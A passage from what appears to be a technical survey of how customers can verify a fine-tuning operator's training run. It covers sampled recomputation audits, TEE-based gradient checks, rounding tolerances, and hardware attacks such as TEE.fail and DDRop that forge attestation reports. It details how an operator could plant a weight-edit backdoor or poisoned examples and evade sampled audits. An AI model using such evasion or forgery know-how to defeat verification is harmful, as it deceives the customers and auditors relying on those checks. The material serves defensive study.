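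These runs used SGD, a simple optimizer. AdamW, which keeps two extra numbers for every weight, raised the slowdown for Llama-3.1-8B with 4 × 8 blocks from 21% to 33%. It also raised the storage to 206.6 gigabytes and the time per check to 83 seconds. Training only an adapter had less overhead, with a slowdown of 16 to 17% and 34.2 seconds per check.

Storage could become the larger problem. The Llama job's 146.2 gigabytes are about nine times the size of the model. The adapter run still needed about 115 gigabytes even though it saved hardly any weights, so most of the space must go to activations and gradients, whose volume grows with the number of steps. At the same rate, a single pass over 100,000 examples would take about 7 terabytes, which the operator has to keep until the customer finishes auditing.

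To save space, the operator stores the weights only at every eighth group of steps and recomputes the ones in between when the customer asks for them. Recomputing takes up to 15.1 seconds per block for the Llama job. The recomputed weights must match the committed hash exactly, so the operator needs the same hardware and software as in the original run, and settings that make the GPU give identical results each time.

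Checking is slow because it runs on CPUs, which are slower than GPUs at this work. Each check takes 48.2 seconds and covers one of the 136 blocks in a job that the GPU finished in about a minute. Checking every block would take about 1 hour and 50 minutes in a single TEE. Several TEEs could share the work, since each block can be checked separately, but most customers would want to check only a sample.

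### The chance of catching a false block

Suppose a run has $N$ blocks, the operator has falsified $k$ of them, and the customer checks $n$ at random. The operator escapes if all $n$ come from the $N-k$ honest blocks:

$$P_{\text{evade}} = \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} = \frac{N-k}{N}\cdot\frac{N-k-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-k-n+1}{N-n+1}$$

With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them false and 10 checked, this comes to about 0.35, so the customer has a 65% chance of catching the operator. If only one block is false, the chance is $n/N$, which is 1% here. To have a 90% chance of catching a single false block, the customer has to check 90% of the run.

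The protection therefore depends on how many blocks each kind of cheating must affect. The table gives Jin and colleagues' detection rates for the Llama job with 4 × 8 blocks. The block counts follow from their formulas, and the last column is the number of checks times 48.2 seconds.

| What the operator does | False blocks, of 136 | Blocks checked | Chance of detection | Time in one TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
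| Skips half the steps | 68 | 7 | 99.3% | 6 min |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 34 | 7 | 87.3% | 6 min |
| Swaps the whole model at one step | 9 | 27 | 87.3% | 22 min |
| Replaces a tenth of the examples | 2 | 27 | 35.9% | 22 min |
| Alters a fifth of the weights at one step | 2 | 41 | 51.4% | 33 min |
| Alters a tenth of the weights at one step | 1 | 68 | 50.0% | 55 min |

Sampling works well against an operator that wants to save money, because skipping enough work to save much leaves false blocks throughout the run. It works much less well against sabotage, which can affect only a few blocks. Jin and colleagues tested BadEdit and Concept-ROT, two published methods of planting a backdoor by editing weights. Both left large errors in the two affected blocks, so checking either block would have exposed the backdoor. But a random audit of 10% of the blocks would include at least one of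 the two only about 19% of the time.

Repeated audits help for the same reason. An operator that cheats every customer will probably be caught by one of them, and Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection would destroy trust in the operator. This is less of a deterrent to someone who wants to plant one backdoor in one customer's model.

For replaced training examples, the customer can do better by checking only input blocks, the ones where data enters the model. The paper gives the detection rate for an "input-only" audit at a sampling rate of 10% as 97.8%, or 99.9% with blocks of 4 steps. The natural reading is that the customer checks a tenth of the input blocks, but this would give much lower rates:

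$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%, \qquad 1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

The exponents are the numbers of false input blocks in the two cases. The published figures appear if the customer spends 10% of *all* blocks on input blocks. Ten per cent of 136 is 13.6, and there are only 16 input blocks, so the customer would be checking about 85% of them:

$$1 - 0.15^2 \approx 97.8\%, \qquad 1 - 0.15^4 \approx 99.9\%$$

Elsewhere the paper uses the narrower meaning. It describes an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples that affects at least 22 input blocks. Checking 10% of the input blocks does give a 90% chance of detecting that attack.

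A customer who negotiates a "10% input audit" should therefore settle which 10% it means, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor may need only a small number of poisoned examples. Sixteen such examples fit into one batch and so into one input block, which an audit of a tenth of the input blocks would probably miss. Checking all 16 input blocks would take about 13 minutes in one TEE and would expose any substitution at the point where the data enters the model.

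### Sharing each step between a CPU TEE and an untrusted GPU

Ge and colleagues keep the CPU TEE involved throughout the run to prove that a company trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient at $C$, averages the gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out. The design is also relevant to customers who don't need differential privacy, because it gives the operator much less to falsify.

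Each training step goes as follows:

1. The TEE and the GPU work out the next batch from a random seed that the TEE chose.
2. The GPU computes and shortens the gradients, and sends their average to the TEE.
3. The TEE rejects the average if it is longer than $C$, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.
4. The TEE decides at random, usually with a 10% probability, whether to recompute this gradient.
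5. The TEE adds the noise and updates its own copy of the weights. It then sends the GPU the seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.

The GPU has to submit its result before the TEE makes the random choice in step 4. The TEE recomputes the chosen gradients while training continues, and issues a certificate only if all of them pass.

In AFTUNE the operator holds the weights, so it can edit them once and hope that nobody checks that block. Here the official copy of the weights stays in the TEE until the end of the run. The operator can cheat only by submitting a false gradient, and the limit $C$ restricts how far each gradient can move the model. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require such a limit, so a service that adopted the design without differential privacy would need to add one.

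If the TEE checks each step with probability $p$ and the operator submits $M$ false gradients, the chance of detection is

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - (1-p)^M$$

At $p = 0.1$ this gives 99.5% for 50 false gradients, 65% for 10 and 10% for one.

The team tested the system with a single GPU and an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 virtual processors. When the TEE checked 10% of the steps, training on eight language tasks took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than the same private training on an unchecked GPU. Extrapolating from five steps, Ge and colleagues estimated that training entirely inside the CPU TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

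If a step takes about nine times as long in the TEE, checking one step in ten keeps its processors busy about 90% of the time, so they can just keep up with the GPU. When 15% of steps are checked, they fall behind and the GPU has to wait, which fits the slowdowns of up to 30.2% that the team measured at that rate. A faster GPU would leave the CPU further behind, so the operator would have to check fewer steps or add processors. The tests used adapters for RoBERTa and GPT-2 models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and nobody has reported how the design performs on an 8-billion-parameter model.

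### The 50-step threshold

A 10% check rate will often miss an operator that falsifies only a few steps. Ge and colleagues accept this because, they argue, so few false steps would gain the operator little. They simulated a company that secretly trains a second model without noise and uses false gradients to steer the official model towards it. With 50 false steps, accuracy or text quality rose by less than one point on every task but one, where it rose by about 2.3 points. Leakage did not measurably increase in two standard tests of whether an outsider can tell whose records were in the training data. The team therefore set 50 false steps as the threshold above which detection must be reliable.

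They describe this as an empirical choice for the attacks they tried. It doesn't cover every possible attack, and their own analysis of the worst case is much less reassuring. An operator that used all its false steps to expose one person's record could multiply the privacy loss by about

$$2N\sqrt{M/T}$$

where $N$ is now the number of training examples and $T$ the number of steps. The paper says that this factor can reach hundreds. For its image-recognition experiment, with 40,000 examples, 5,000 steps and 50 false ones, the formula gives 8,000. The authors reply that such an attack would do nothing for accuracy, so a company that only wants a better model has no reason to try it.

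The threshold doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. Fifty steps were at most 1% of the runs used to set it, but they would be 39% of the 128-step job. The simulated company wanted a more accurate model, whereas someone planting a backdoor wants particular behaviour on particular inputs and may need far fewer steps.

### How much numerical difference to allow

A GPU rarely gives exactly the same result as a CPU, even when the operator is honest. Computers round after each operation, and the two chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. The verifier has to accept small differences or it would reject honest runs, but a dishonest operator can hide changes of the same size.

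AFTUNE accepts a recomputed result $\hat{y}$ if its relative distance from the recorded result $y$ is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert_2}{\lVert y \rVert_2} \le \tau$$

Jin and colleagues tested whether an operator could hide tampering within the rounding differences that the check allows. For training in bf16, they searched for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model get one chosen example wrong. These changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so the check would catch them. In bf16 inference, however, changes to the activations large enough to alter an answer often fell within the range of normal rounding. Jin and colleagues doubt that an operator could compute such changes in the time it has to answer a customer, but they still recommend 32-bit numbers as the minimum for audited inference,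 which would double the memory that the weights take up.

The training test measured one change against one check, but Ge and colleagues worry about small changes that add up. In their longest RoBERTa runs on the question-matching task, which lasted 14,210 steps, a difference of up to 0.0016 times $C$ counts as ordinary. Without a further limit, an operator that stayed just below this at every step could move the model by a total of about 23 times $C$, roughly as much as 23 completely false gradients.

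The TEE adds up the differences it finds in the steps it checks, and stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed limit. If a single difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers. It rejects the step if the difference is still too large, and otherwise counts it against a second limit. Because the operator doesn't know which steps the TEE will check, these limits also restrict what it can hide in the unchecked ones. For the RoBERTa models, an operator has at most a 5% chance of hiding more than 5.48 times $C$ over the whole run and still getting a certificate. For GPT-2, the same bound applies to hiding more than 9.5 times $C$.

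The two papers don't contradict each other. In a run with only 16 groups of steps, small changes have few chances to add up, so the margin that Jin and colleagues found is probably wide enough. It is less clear whether that margin is wide enough for a run of many thousands of steps, and AFTUNE doesn't keep a running total of these changes.

Setting a budget also takes work, because Ge and colleagues have to measure normal differences for each combination of GPU and TEE and repeat this when the GPU model changes. They aimed to stop no more than one in 1,000 honest runs, but could test the final settings on only one new run. For GPT-2, the system would miss this target if normal differences were just 30% larger than measured.

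Xia and colleagues' auditing system requires every recomputed number to match exactly, because small changes hidden within a tolerance can accumulate.

### Is it still impractical to protect the whole run?

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE on the premise that training a large model entirely inside a TEE is impractical. Their evidence is convincing for CPUs. A small image model took 210.7 seconds to train in the CPU TEE and 6.8 seconds on an unprotected GPU, and the language models didn't fit into the TEE's 16 gigabytes of memory. But they did not measure a GPU in confidential mode, although they trained on Blackwell-generation RTX PRO 6000 cards.

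Asad and Grunseid's measurements contradict the premise for jobs that fit on one recent server. They found slowdowns of 11 to 24% on eight B200s, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. AFTUNE slowed much smaller models by 11 to 36%, not counting the time needed to check blocks. The models and machines differ too much for an exact comparison, but protecting the whole run no longer seems to slow it more than recording it for a later audit does, and protection covers every step instead of a sample.

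Recomputation still makes sense for older GPUs, for other kinds of AI chip and for jobs that need several servers, where nobody has published the overhead of confidential training. The customer also needs a reference value only for the checking program, not for the operator's entire training software. The checking program could be the same for every operator, and it would catch faults in the training program as well as deliberate cheating. Both approaches depend on a CPU's attestation key staying secret.

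### Checks that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The customer has to trust only the mathematics, but producing the proof takes far longer than the calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, 128 steps would take 32 hours, and VGG-11 is much smaller than an 8-billion-parameter language model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapter training the natural starting point for such proofs, because only the small adapter changes.

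Proving something about the finished model takes much less computation. In Liang and colleagues' method, the operator commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the operator proves what score the model gets on them. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training took. Verification took less than half a second. But the proof doesn't show how the operator trained the model, so a model trained on the wrong data would pass if it scored well enough.

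vTune's planted markers need neither proofs nor recomputation, and the customer pays for little more than the extra examples and some test prompts. But an operator that did half the work could pass.

The remaining option is to repeat the training on another GPU and compare the results exactly. Xia and colleagues showed that this is possible for adapters on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 steps they repeated gave identical results when the GPUs and software matched and the settings forced the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order. The operator has to use these settings during the original training, which took 13.4 to 49.9% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model, with the largest increase for the longest texts. The auditor also has to see the weights and the training data, which rules out most proprietary models.

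Xia and colleagues also sample steps, with the same chance of catching false ones as AFTUNE. Checking 10 of 200 steps gives a 5% chance of catching a single false step and about a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten. They tried to improve on random sampling by first checking the steps with the most unusual training records. When the operator had secretly raised the learning rate at some steps, this cut the time for an equally reliable audit by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the operator had skipped updates, the records didn't help locate the false steps, and the audit took 38% longer than random sampling. The audit times were measured, but the researchers used their knowledge of the cheating to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

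*OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the need for matching hardware. Its developers trained a language model from scratch so that anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary PC, a Mac or a consumer NVIDIA card and get the same bits. They published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Bit-for-bit reproducibility made the central matrix multiplications several times slower than normal, which is partly why the team trained on only about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model.

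For a job as short as the running example, the customer may not need to sample. If the base model is open and the operator used reproducible settings, the customer can rent the same kind of GPU for a few minutes, repeat all 128 steps and compare the hash of the final weights with that of the weights it received.

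## Attacks that read protected memory and extract attestation keys

A side channel reveals a secret through traces that a computation leaves outside its protected area, such as its timing or memory traffic. A leaked attestation key lets its holder sign false reports on any computer, and the customer can't tell them from genuine ones. Leaked training examples, by contrast, don't make a run dishonest.

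### Deterministic memory encryption

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules. The encryption is deterministic, which means that the same content at the same address gives the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes its method, AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. In simplified form:

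$$T = E_{K_2}(a), \qquad C = E_{K_1}(P \oplus T) \oplus T$$

$P$ is the plaintext block, $C$ is the ciphertext, $a$ is the block's physical address, $E$ is the AES cipher with keys $K_1$ and $K_2$, and $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR. Because the encryption depends on $a$, the same content produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But writing the same content to the same address again produces the same $C$, so an observer who sees $C$ repeat at that address knows that the content has repeated.

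How much this reveals depends on how many values the block could have. A random 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, too many to list, but a block that holds only a yes or a no has two possible ciphertexts. An observer who works out which is which can read the block from then on. Intel calls a list that matches ciphertexts to values a dictionary, and notes that the encryption works best when a physical attacker can see the ciphertext only once.

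Cryptographic software is vulnerable because it often processes a secret number in small pieces, each with few possible values. The usual defence against side channels is constant-time code, which takes the same time and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. *Obelix* (2025), which proposes a way to disguise such traces, points out that constant-time code is particularly vulnerable here. It reuses the same addresses, which gives the observer many ciphertexts to compare.

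Intel used a stronger design in the first version of SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an older TEE that protects single programs. It added a fresh value to the encryption at every write, so writing the same content again produced different ciphertext. The processor had to store all these values and protect them from tampering, which was feasible only for a small memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The 16 gigabytes of weights in the running example are about 30 times the old limit.

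### From the hypervisor to the memory bus

The first attacks on this weakness in AMD's confidential virtual machines needed only software. The host couldn't decrypt a virtual machine's memory, but it could read the ciphertext and watch it change. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several such attacks published between 2021 and 2025. The earliest broke constant-time cryptography, and one from 2025 recovered neural networks' input data. Wilke's doctoral thesis on the Intel and AMD designs traces the problem to the trend towards deterministic encryption without protection against altered or outdated data.

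Intel and AMD have both blocked this software route on recent processors. When the host tries to read memory protected by Intel's TDX, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. AMD has added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to block this route.

These defences don't apply to an attacker who reads the electrical signals between the processor and the memory modules. This requires an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn a program's secrets just from the memory addresses it accessed. Such a setup reportedly cost about $170,000, which made the attack seem unlikely.

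In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which used a far cheaper interposer to extract cryptographic keys from SGX on servers with DDR4 memory (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM, an attack that also tampers with memory traffic. Intel confirmed that both methods could expose SGX attestation keys, but they were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, and newer servers with DDR5 memory had still not been broken.

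### What TEE.fail extracted

TEE.fail, which became public later that month, extended the attack to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a service operator that owns its servers has both.

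Each Intel machine has a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation key that the Quoting Enclave uses to sign reports. Intel issues a certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning that it was fully trusted and had every security update. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any TDX or SGX report without a TEE.

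On AMD, the team took signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine with Ciphertext Hiding. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The result is still serious for a fine-tuning customer, because the key $k$ that signs the training manifest is also an ordinary software key inside the virtual machine. If $k$ leaks, an attacker could sign a false manifest and present it with a genuine attestation report.

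The researchers then tested real applications:

- BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, uses TDX so that participants need not trust the operators of its machines. A malicious operator could extract secrets and trade on them without detection.
- Secret Network's blockchain ran on SGX, with one master key shared among its machines. The team obtained the master key by reading a machine's own key from memory, and didn't need a forged report.
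- Dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, runs containers under TDX. With forged TDX reports, the team broke the protection of every application that relied on it.

The dstack test included GPUs. The team ran a programming notebook and a language-model interface with no TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation because the team presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as its own.

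### What a dishonest operator could claim

Suppose an operator with a stolen Intel key runs the 128-step job on an ordinary server, replaces 50 of the 2,048 examples and stops after 64 steps. It then forges a report for the agreed image. None of the verifier's six checks would catch it:

| Check | Why the forged report passes |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The key comes from a genuine Intel processor |
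| Revocation | Intel doesn't know that the key has leaked |
| Firmware version | The processor had current firmware |
| Nonce | The operator receives the nonce before it signs |
| Debug flag | The operator writes that debug mode is off |
| Reference value | The operator copies the published value |

The report's free field would contain the hash of a public key that the operator made itself. The operator could read the customer's examples, because either the customer would encrypt them with that key or a key broker would release the decryption key. The operator could then sign a manifest with the agreed code hash, the hash of the customer's unaltered file, and the hash of the weights it delivers. The customer's hash of the downloaded weights would match the one in the manifest. The evidence would support all five claims, even though the data and steps claims were false.

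The same forgery would defeat an audit in a CPU TEE on the operator's premises, because the operator could sign the result without recomputing anything. A customer who repeated the whole run on another GPU under reproducible settings would still detect the fraud, because the final weights would differ.

### Physical attacks as "out of scope"

The manufacturers don't dispute the results. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) gave a similar answer to WireTap and Battering RAM, declined to issue a CVE, and did not change its position after TEE.fail. It said its encryption offers limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, and that it had published these limits in 2021.

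*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains why the threat model excludes physical attacks. The company that runs a cloud server usually both hosts the physical machine and operates the hypervisor. The designers trust the company as host but not as operator. On this view, the attacks confirm that the designers were right to exclude physical attacks.

Buyers may have thought that physical attacks were covered. Wombatech (2025) collected public statements that omitted or contradicted the exclusion of these attacks. Anthropic, for example, wrote that the protected environment "includes protections against physical attacks", and Meta described protection against anyone with physical access to the hardware.

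The manufacturers' answer is reasonable for a customer whose service operator rents servers from a reputable cloud company. The operator can't open the servers, and the cloud company has little to gain from falsifying one customer's fine-tuning job. A dishonest technician would have to install equipment inside a guarded building. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier equipment, such as the DDR5 interposers of 2025, was easier to notice because it was bulky and had to slow the memory bus.

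The threat model assumes the physical host is trusted, so it does not protect a customer when the host is the service operator whose honesty the customer wants to check. An operator that owns the machines can attack them in private for as long as it likes, with equipment that costs far less than the servers. One stolen key could be used to forge attestations for many customers' jobs until Intel revoked it.

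Even an operator that really rents cloud servers could buy a single Intel server, extract its key, and claim that its reports come from the cloud. An ordinary attestation report identifies the processor but doesn't show who has it, so the customer can't tell whether the processor belongs to the cloud provider or the operator.

### Attacks that need only software

Shen and Qin extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware. The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to change the firmware stored on the motherboard. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect against a hostile host, so this attack falls within the threat model.

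AMD's signing keys depend on the firmware version through a chain of hashes that starts from a secret seed in the chip. In simplified form:

$$s_{255} = \text{seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware with version number $i$ receives a key based on $s_i$. Someone who breaks version 10 can calculate the values for versions 0 to 10, but can't reverse the hash to get version 11. An update should therefore restore trust after a theft. This protection fails if the seed leaks, because the thief can calculate the value for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released. Shen and Qin recovered the seed by combining a firmware flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021 with missing write protection on the chip's permanent storage.

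AMD had addressed the older flaw for SEV-SNP by including the version of the running firmware in the attestation report. That defence no longer helps once an attacker can sign a report for any version. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the new attack depends on the earlier one. It does, but Shen and Qin showed that attackers can still exploit outdated firmware, and the code that loads it is permanently built into the chip. A cautious verifier would reject reports from Milan processors unless it trusted whoever controls the host. The researchers did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

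A newer attack, *SKYFALL* (CVE-2026-40671), lets privileged software on AMD processors read data left in the cache, including data from SEV-SNP virtual machines. Ciphertext Hiding can't prevent this, because the cached data is unencrypted. The published summary reports leaked data from virtual machines but no stolen attestation key, so the more direct danger for a fine-tuning customer is a leak of the manifest key $k$.

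### Revoking a stolen key

Intel or AMD can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. An operator that steals a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone, and a passive interposer leaves no trace in the attestation report.

Revocation can also be slow. *TEE Anchor* notes that somebody must first report the problem to the manufacturer, which may then take time to act. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process that adds updated components to the trusted set, after which relying parties can check for the updates. This helps with flaws that an update can fix, but deterministic encryption isn't one of them. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a machine that was already up to date.

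### Proving who holds the machine

The main response has been to add evidence about where a machine is or who owns it. The manufacturer ties each attestation key to a processor's unique identifier, so a report signed with a stolen key still identifies the chip the key came from. If a cloud company publishes a signed list of the chips in its data centres, the customer can reject any report from a chip that isn't on the list. This would rule out reports signed with a key extracted from a server in the operator's own office.

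Several groups have proposed or built versions of this idea:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for a registered cloud company | Works only with SEV-SNP, and AMD intends it for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or a party acting for the owner | Work only with SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre operator | Needs a TPM, which adds about 300 to 550 milliseconds and its own weaknesses |
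| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Members must check each machine and vote to add it |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation the customer trusts | Exists as a prototype |

Much of this comparison comes from *TEE Anchor*, which naturally favours its own design. In its tests, verification took only about 5 milliseconds longer on Intel machines, which supports the claim that the check is quick. It also covers AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm test used an emulator.

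Intel's version is further along as a product, with open-source tools that create and check ownership statements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), still a draft in July 2026, proposes a common format. It has no built-in way to revoke a single statement, so the signer has to rely mainly on an expiry date. Intel's tool sets that date five years ahead by default, so if a cloud company sells a server after two years, the statement could remain valid for another three. The draft recommends shorter periods.

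*Mind the Gap*, a post introducing Data Center Execution Assurance, describes a protocol that combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre operator. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain services have begun to adopt such checks since TEE.fail, and that some are implementing stricter lists of individually approved processors.

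All of these methods depend on who signs the endorsement. Bronk and colleagues state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, who may not be the machine's owner. If a fine-tuning operator signs for its own servers, the customer learns only that the operator can open them. A signature from an independent cloud company means much more, but the customer still has to trust that company's staff and building security.

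A server's previous owner could extract a key before selling the machine to a cloud company, and the chip would then appear on an honest list. On Intel machines, the new owner can reduce this risk with a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity and separates it from endorsements of the old one.

### Changes to the hardware

A lasting fix would restore encryption that produces different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same content. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in current processors with a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions), so customers would need new chips. The new design would have to protect up to a terabyte of memory without slowing it too much. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* described waiting for such a fix as unrealistic.

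Some recent Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode, which stores a short check value with each piece of memory. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, but in an April 2026 paper it rates secrecy against physical attackers as only "partial" with or without the mode. The check detects changes to memory, and an observer can build a dictionary without making any.

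Programmers can make dictionaries less useful by mixing fresh random values into sensitive data at every write. Intel warns that adding a random value once only makes the dictionary larger, and that changing the value at every write takes extra storage. A fine-tuning service could do this in the code that handles its manifest key, but not for Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, because Intel supplies and signs the program that uses that key.

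## Attacks that restore old state or forge measurements

An operator can get a genuine processor to sign a false report without stealing its attestation key. In 2026 researchers did this on both Intel and AMD servers. Some of these attacks use rollback, which means returning a system to an older valid state undetected. Freshness, the guarantee that data read back is the latest version written, protects against rollback.

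Rollback can affect a training run at three levels:

- **Memory.** The processor reads an old value as if it were current. The training program might reuse an old batch or setting. The processor also keeps its records about each virtual machine in memory, including the launch measurement, so a rollback there can corrupt the evidence as well as the run.
- **Storage.** The host returns an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state) or an old version of the dataset. Training then resumes from the wrong weights or uses the wrong examples.
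- **Firmware.** The host reinstalls a version with a known flaw, then uses the flaw to tamper with the run or with its attestation report.

Encryption and signatures don't prevent rollback, because the old data or firmware was genuine to begin with.

### Why encrypted memory can be out of date

Suppose the processor writes a value $P_1$ to address $a$ and later replaces it with $P_2$. The memory should contain first $C_1$ and then $C_2$:

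$$C_1 = E_K(a, P_1), \qquad C_2 = E_K(a, P_2)$$

If the second write never reaches the memory module, $C_1$ is still there and decrypts correctly to $P_1$. A check value computed from the address and the ciphertext doesn't help, because the old check value is still there too and matches. To notice the missing write, the processor has to include a version number $v$ in the check:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, v, C)$$

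MAC stands for message authentication code, a check value that only the holder of the key $K$ can compute. The processor must also stop an attacker from rolling back $v$, and the safest place to store $v$ is inside the chip. But a terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and no processor has room for that many version numbers.

The usual solution is a tree of check values in ordinary memory, with only its top on the chip. If each node covers eight nodes below it, a tree for 512 megabytes has 8 levels and a tree for a terabyte has 12. Checking the levels takes time and memory bandwidth. The server versions of Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP, all omit freshness checks to protect large memories.

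### From CacheWarp to Battering RAM

*CacheWarp* showed in 2023 that a hostile host could use software alone to make a virtual machine on an AMD processor continue with old data. The attack discarded some of the machine's recent changes before they reached memory. It worked against SEV-SNP, which AMD had designed to protect integrity, and didn't depend on any particular program in the virtual machine.

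BadRAM followed in 2024. Wilke explains that an attacker with brief physical access to the memory modules could make two addresses point to the same memory location. The host could then change protected data through the second address, which the researchers used to forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. Intel's SGX and TDX already had defences against the attack. Server makers such as MiTAC Computing distributed firmware fixes for AMD machines.

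Battering RAM (2025) evaded the checks that processors run at startup to detect such duplicate addresses, using an interposer that cost about $50 and created them only after startup. Intel says this gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the researchers thought a real defence would require redesigning memory encryption. Their method worked only on DDR4 memory. Newer servers use DDR5, whose different command format makes creating duplicate addresses this way impractical.

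### DDRop and the forged TDX measurement

DDRop, which became public in September 2026, brought active tampering to DDR5. Its interposer makes the memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting the loss. De Meulemeester and colleagues built the interposer from $159 of parts, not counting labour and development. It runs at the memory's full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. After that single visit, the attacker works entirely through software, using control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the motherboard's startup firmware).

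The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The earlier DDR5 attack, TEE.fail, could only read data. The researchers suppressed writes from the TDX module, which gave their own virtual machine access to memory that only the module should control. TDX's integrity mode determined what they could do next. The default mode relies on access rules, while the optional stronger mode adds the cryptographic check value described in the previous section.

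| Result on Intel TDX | Default mode | Stronger mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switch another virtual machine into debug mode | Shown | Not shown |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Shown | Also possible |

The stronger mode prevents tampering with data encrypted under another virtual machine's key, but it can't stop an attacker from altering the record of a virtual machine the attacker launched, because that record uses the machine's own key. A cloud tenant who fears a hostile host would gain a lot from this mode, but a fine-tuning customer would gain less, because the operator launches the virtual machine and may also be the attacker.

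In the running example, a dishonest operator could start an image that secretly uses batches of 8 and replace its launch measurement with the agreed one. The TDX module would then issue a report with a genuine signature, the current firmware version and the customer's nonce. The runtime registers wouldn't expose the fraud either. They are reliable only if the firmware records the next stage correctly, and the customer's evidence that it does is the forged launch measurement.

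In the default mode, the operator could instead sign a training manifest for a run that never happened. It could run the agreed image, switch it into debug mode and copy the key that signs the manifest. Each attempt to enable debug mode had a 50% chance of success, so it took two attempts on average. The researchers restored the original data afterwards, so the virtual machine's attestation report showed nothing unusual.

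DDRop also interferes with virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated forged reports only on TDX. The attack produces false reports only on a machine with the interposer installed, whereas a stolen Intel key can sign reports on any computer. A list of approved chips therefore helps if an independent company guards the listed machines, but not if the operator has put its own servers on the list.

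The researchers told AMD and Intel before publication. Both companies had already said that this kind of attack was out of scope when they responded to the 2025 interposers.

### Software attacks through AMD's interconnect

A group at ETH Zurich forged AMD attestation reports without physical access. Modern server processors consist of several small chips joined by an interconnect, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric. The AMD Secure Processor, which measures virtual machines and signs their reports, sends its reads and writes through this interconnect, but the host's BIOS and hypervisor can change some of the interconnect's settings.

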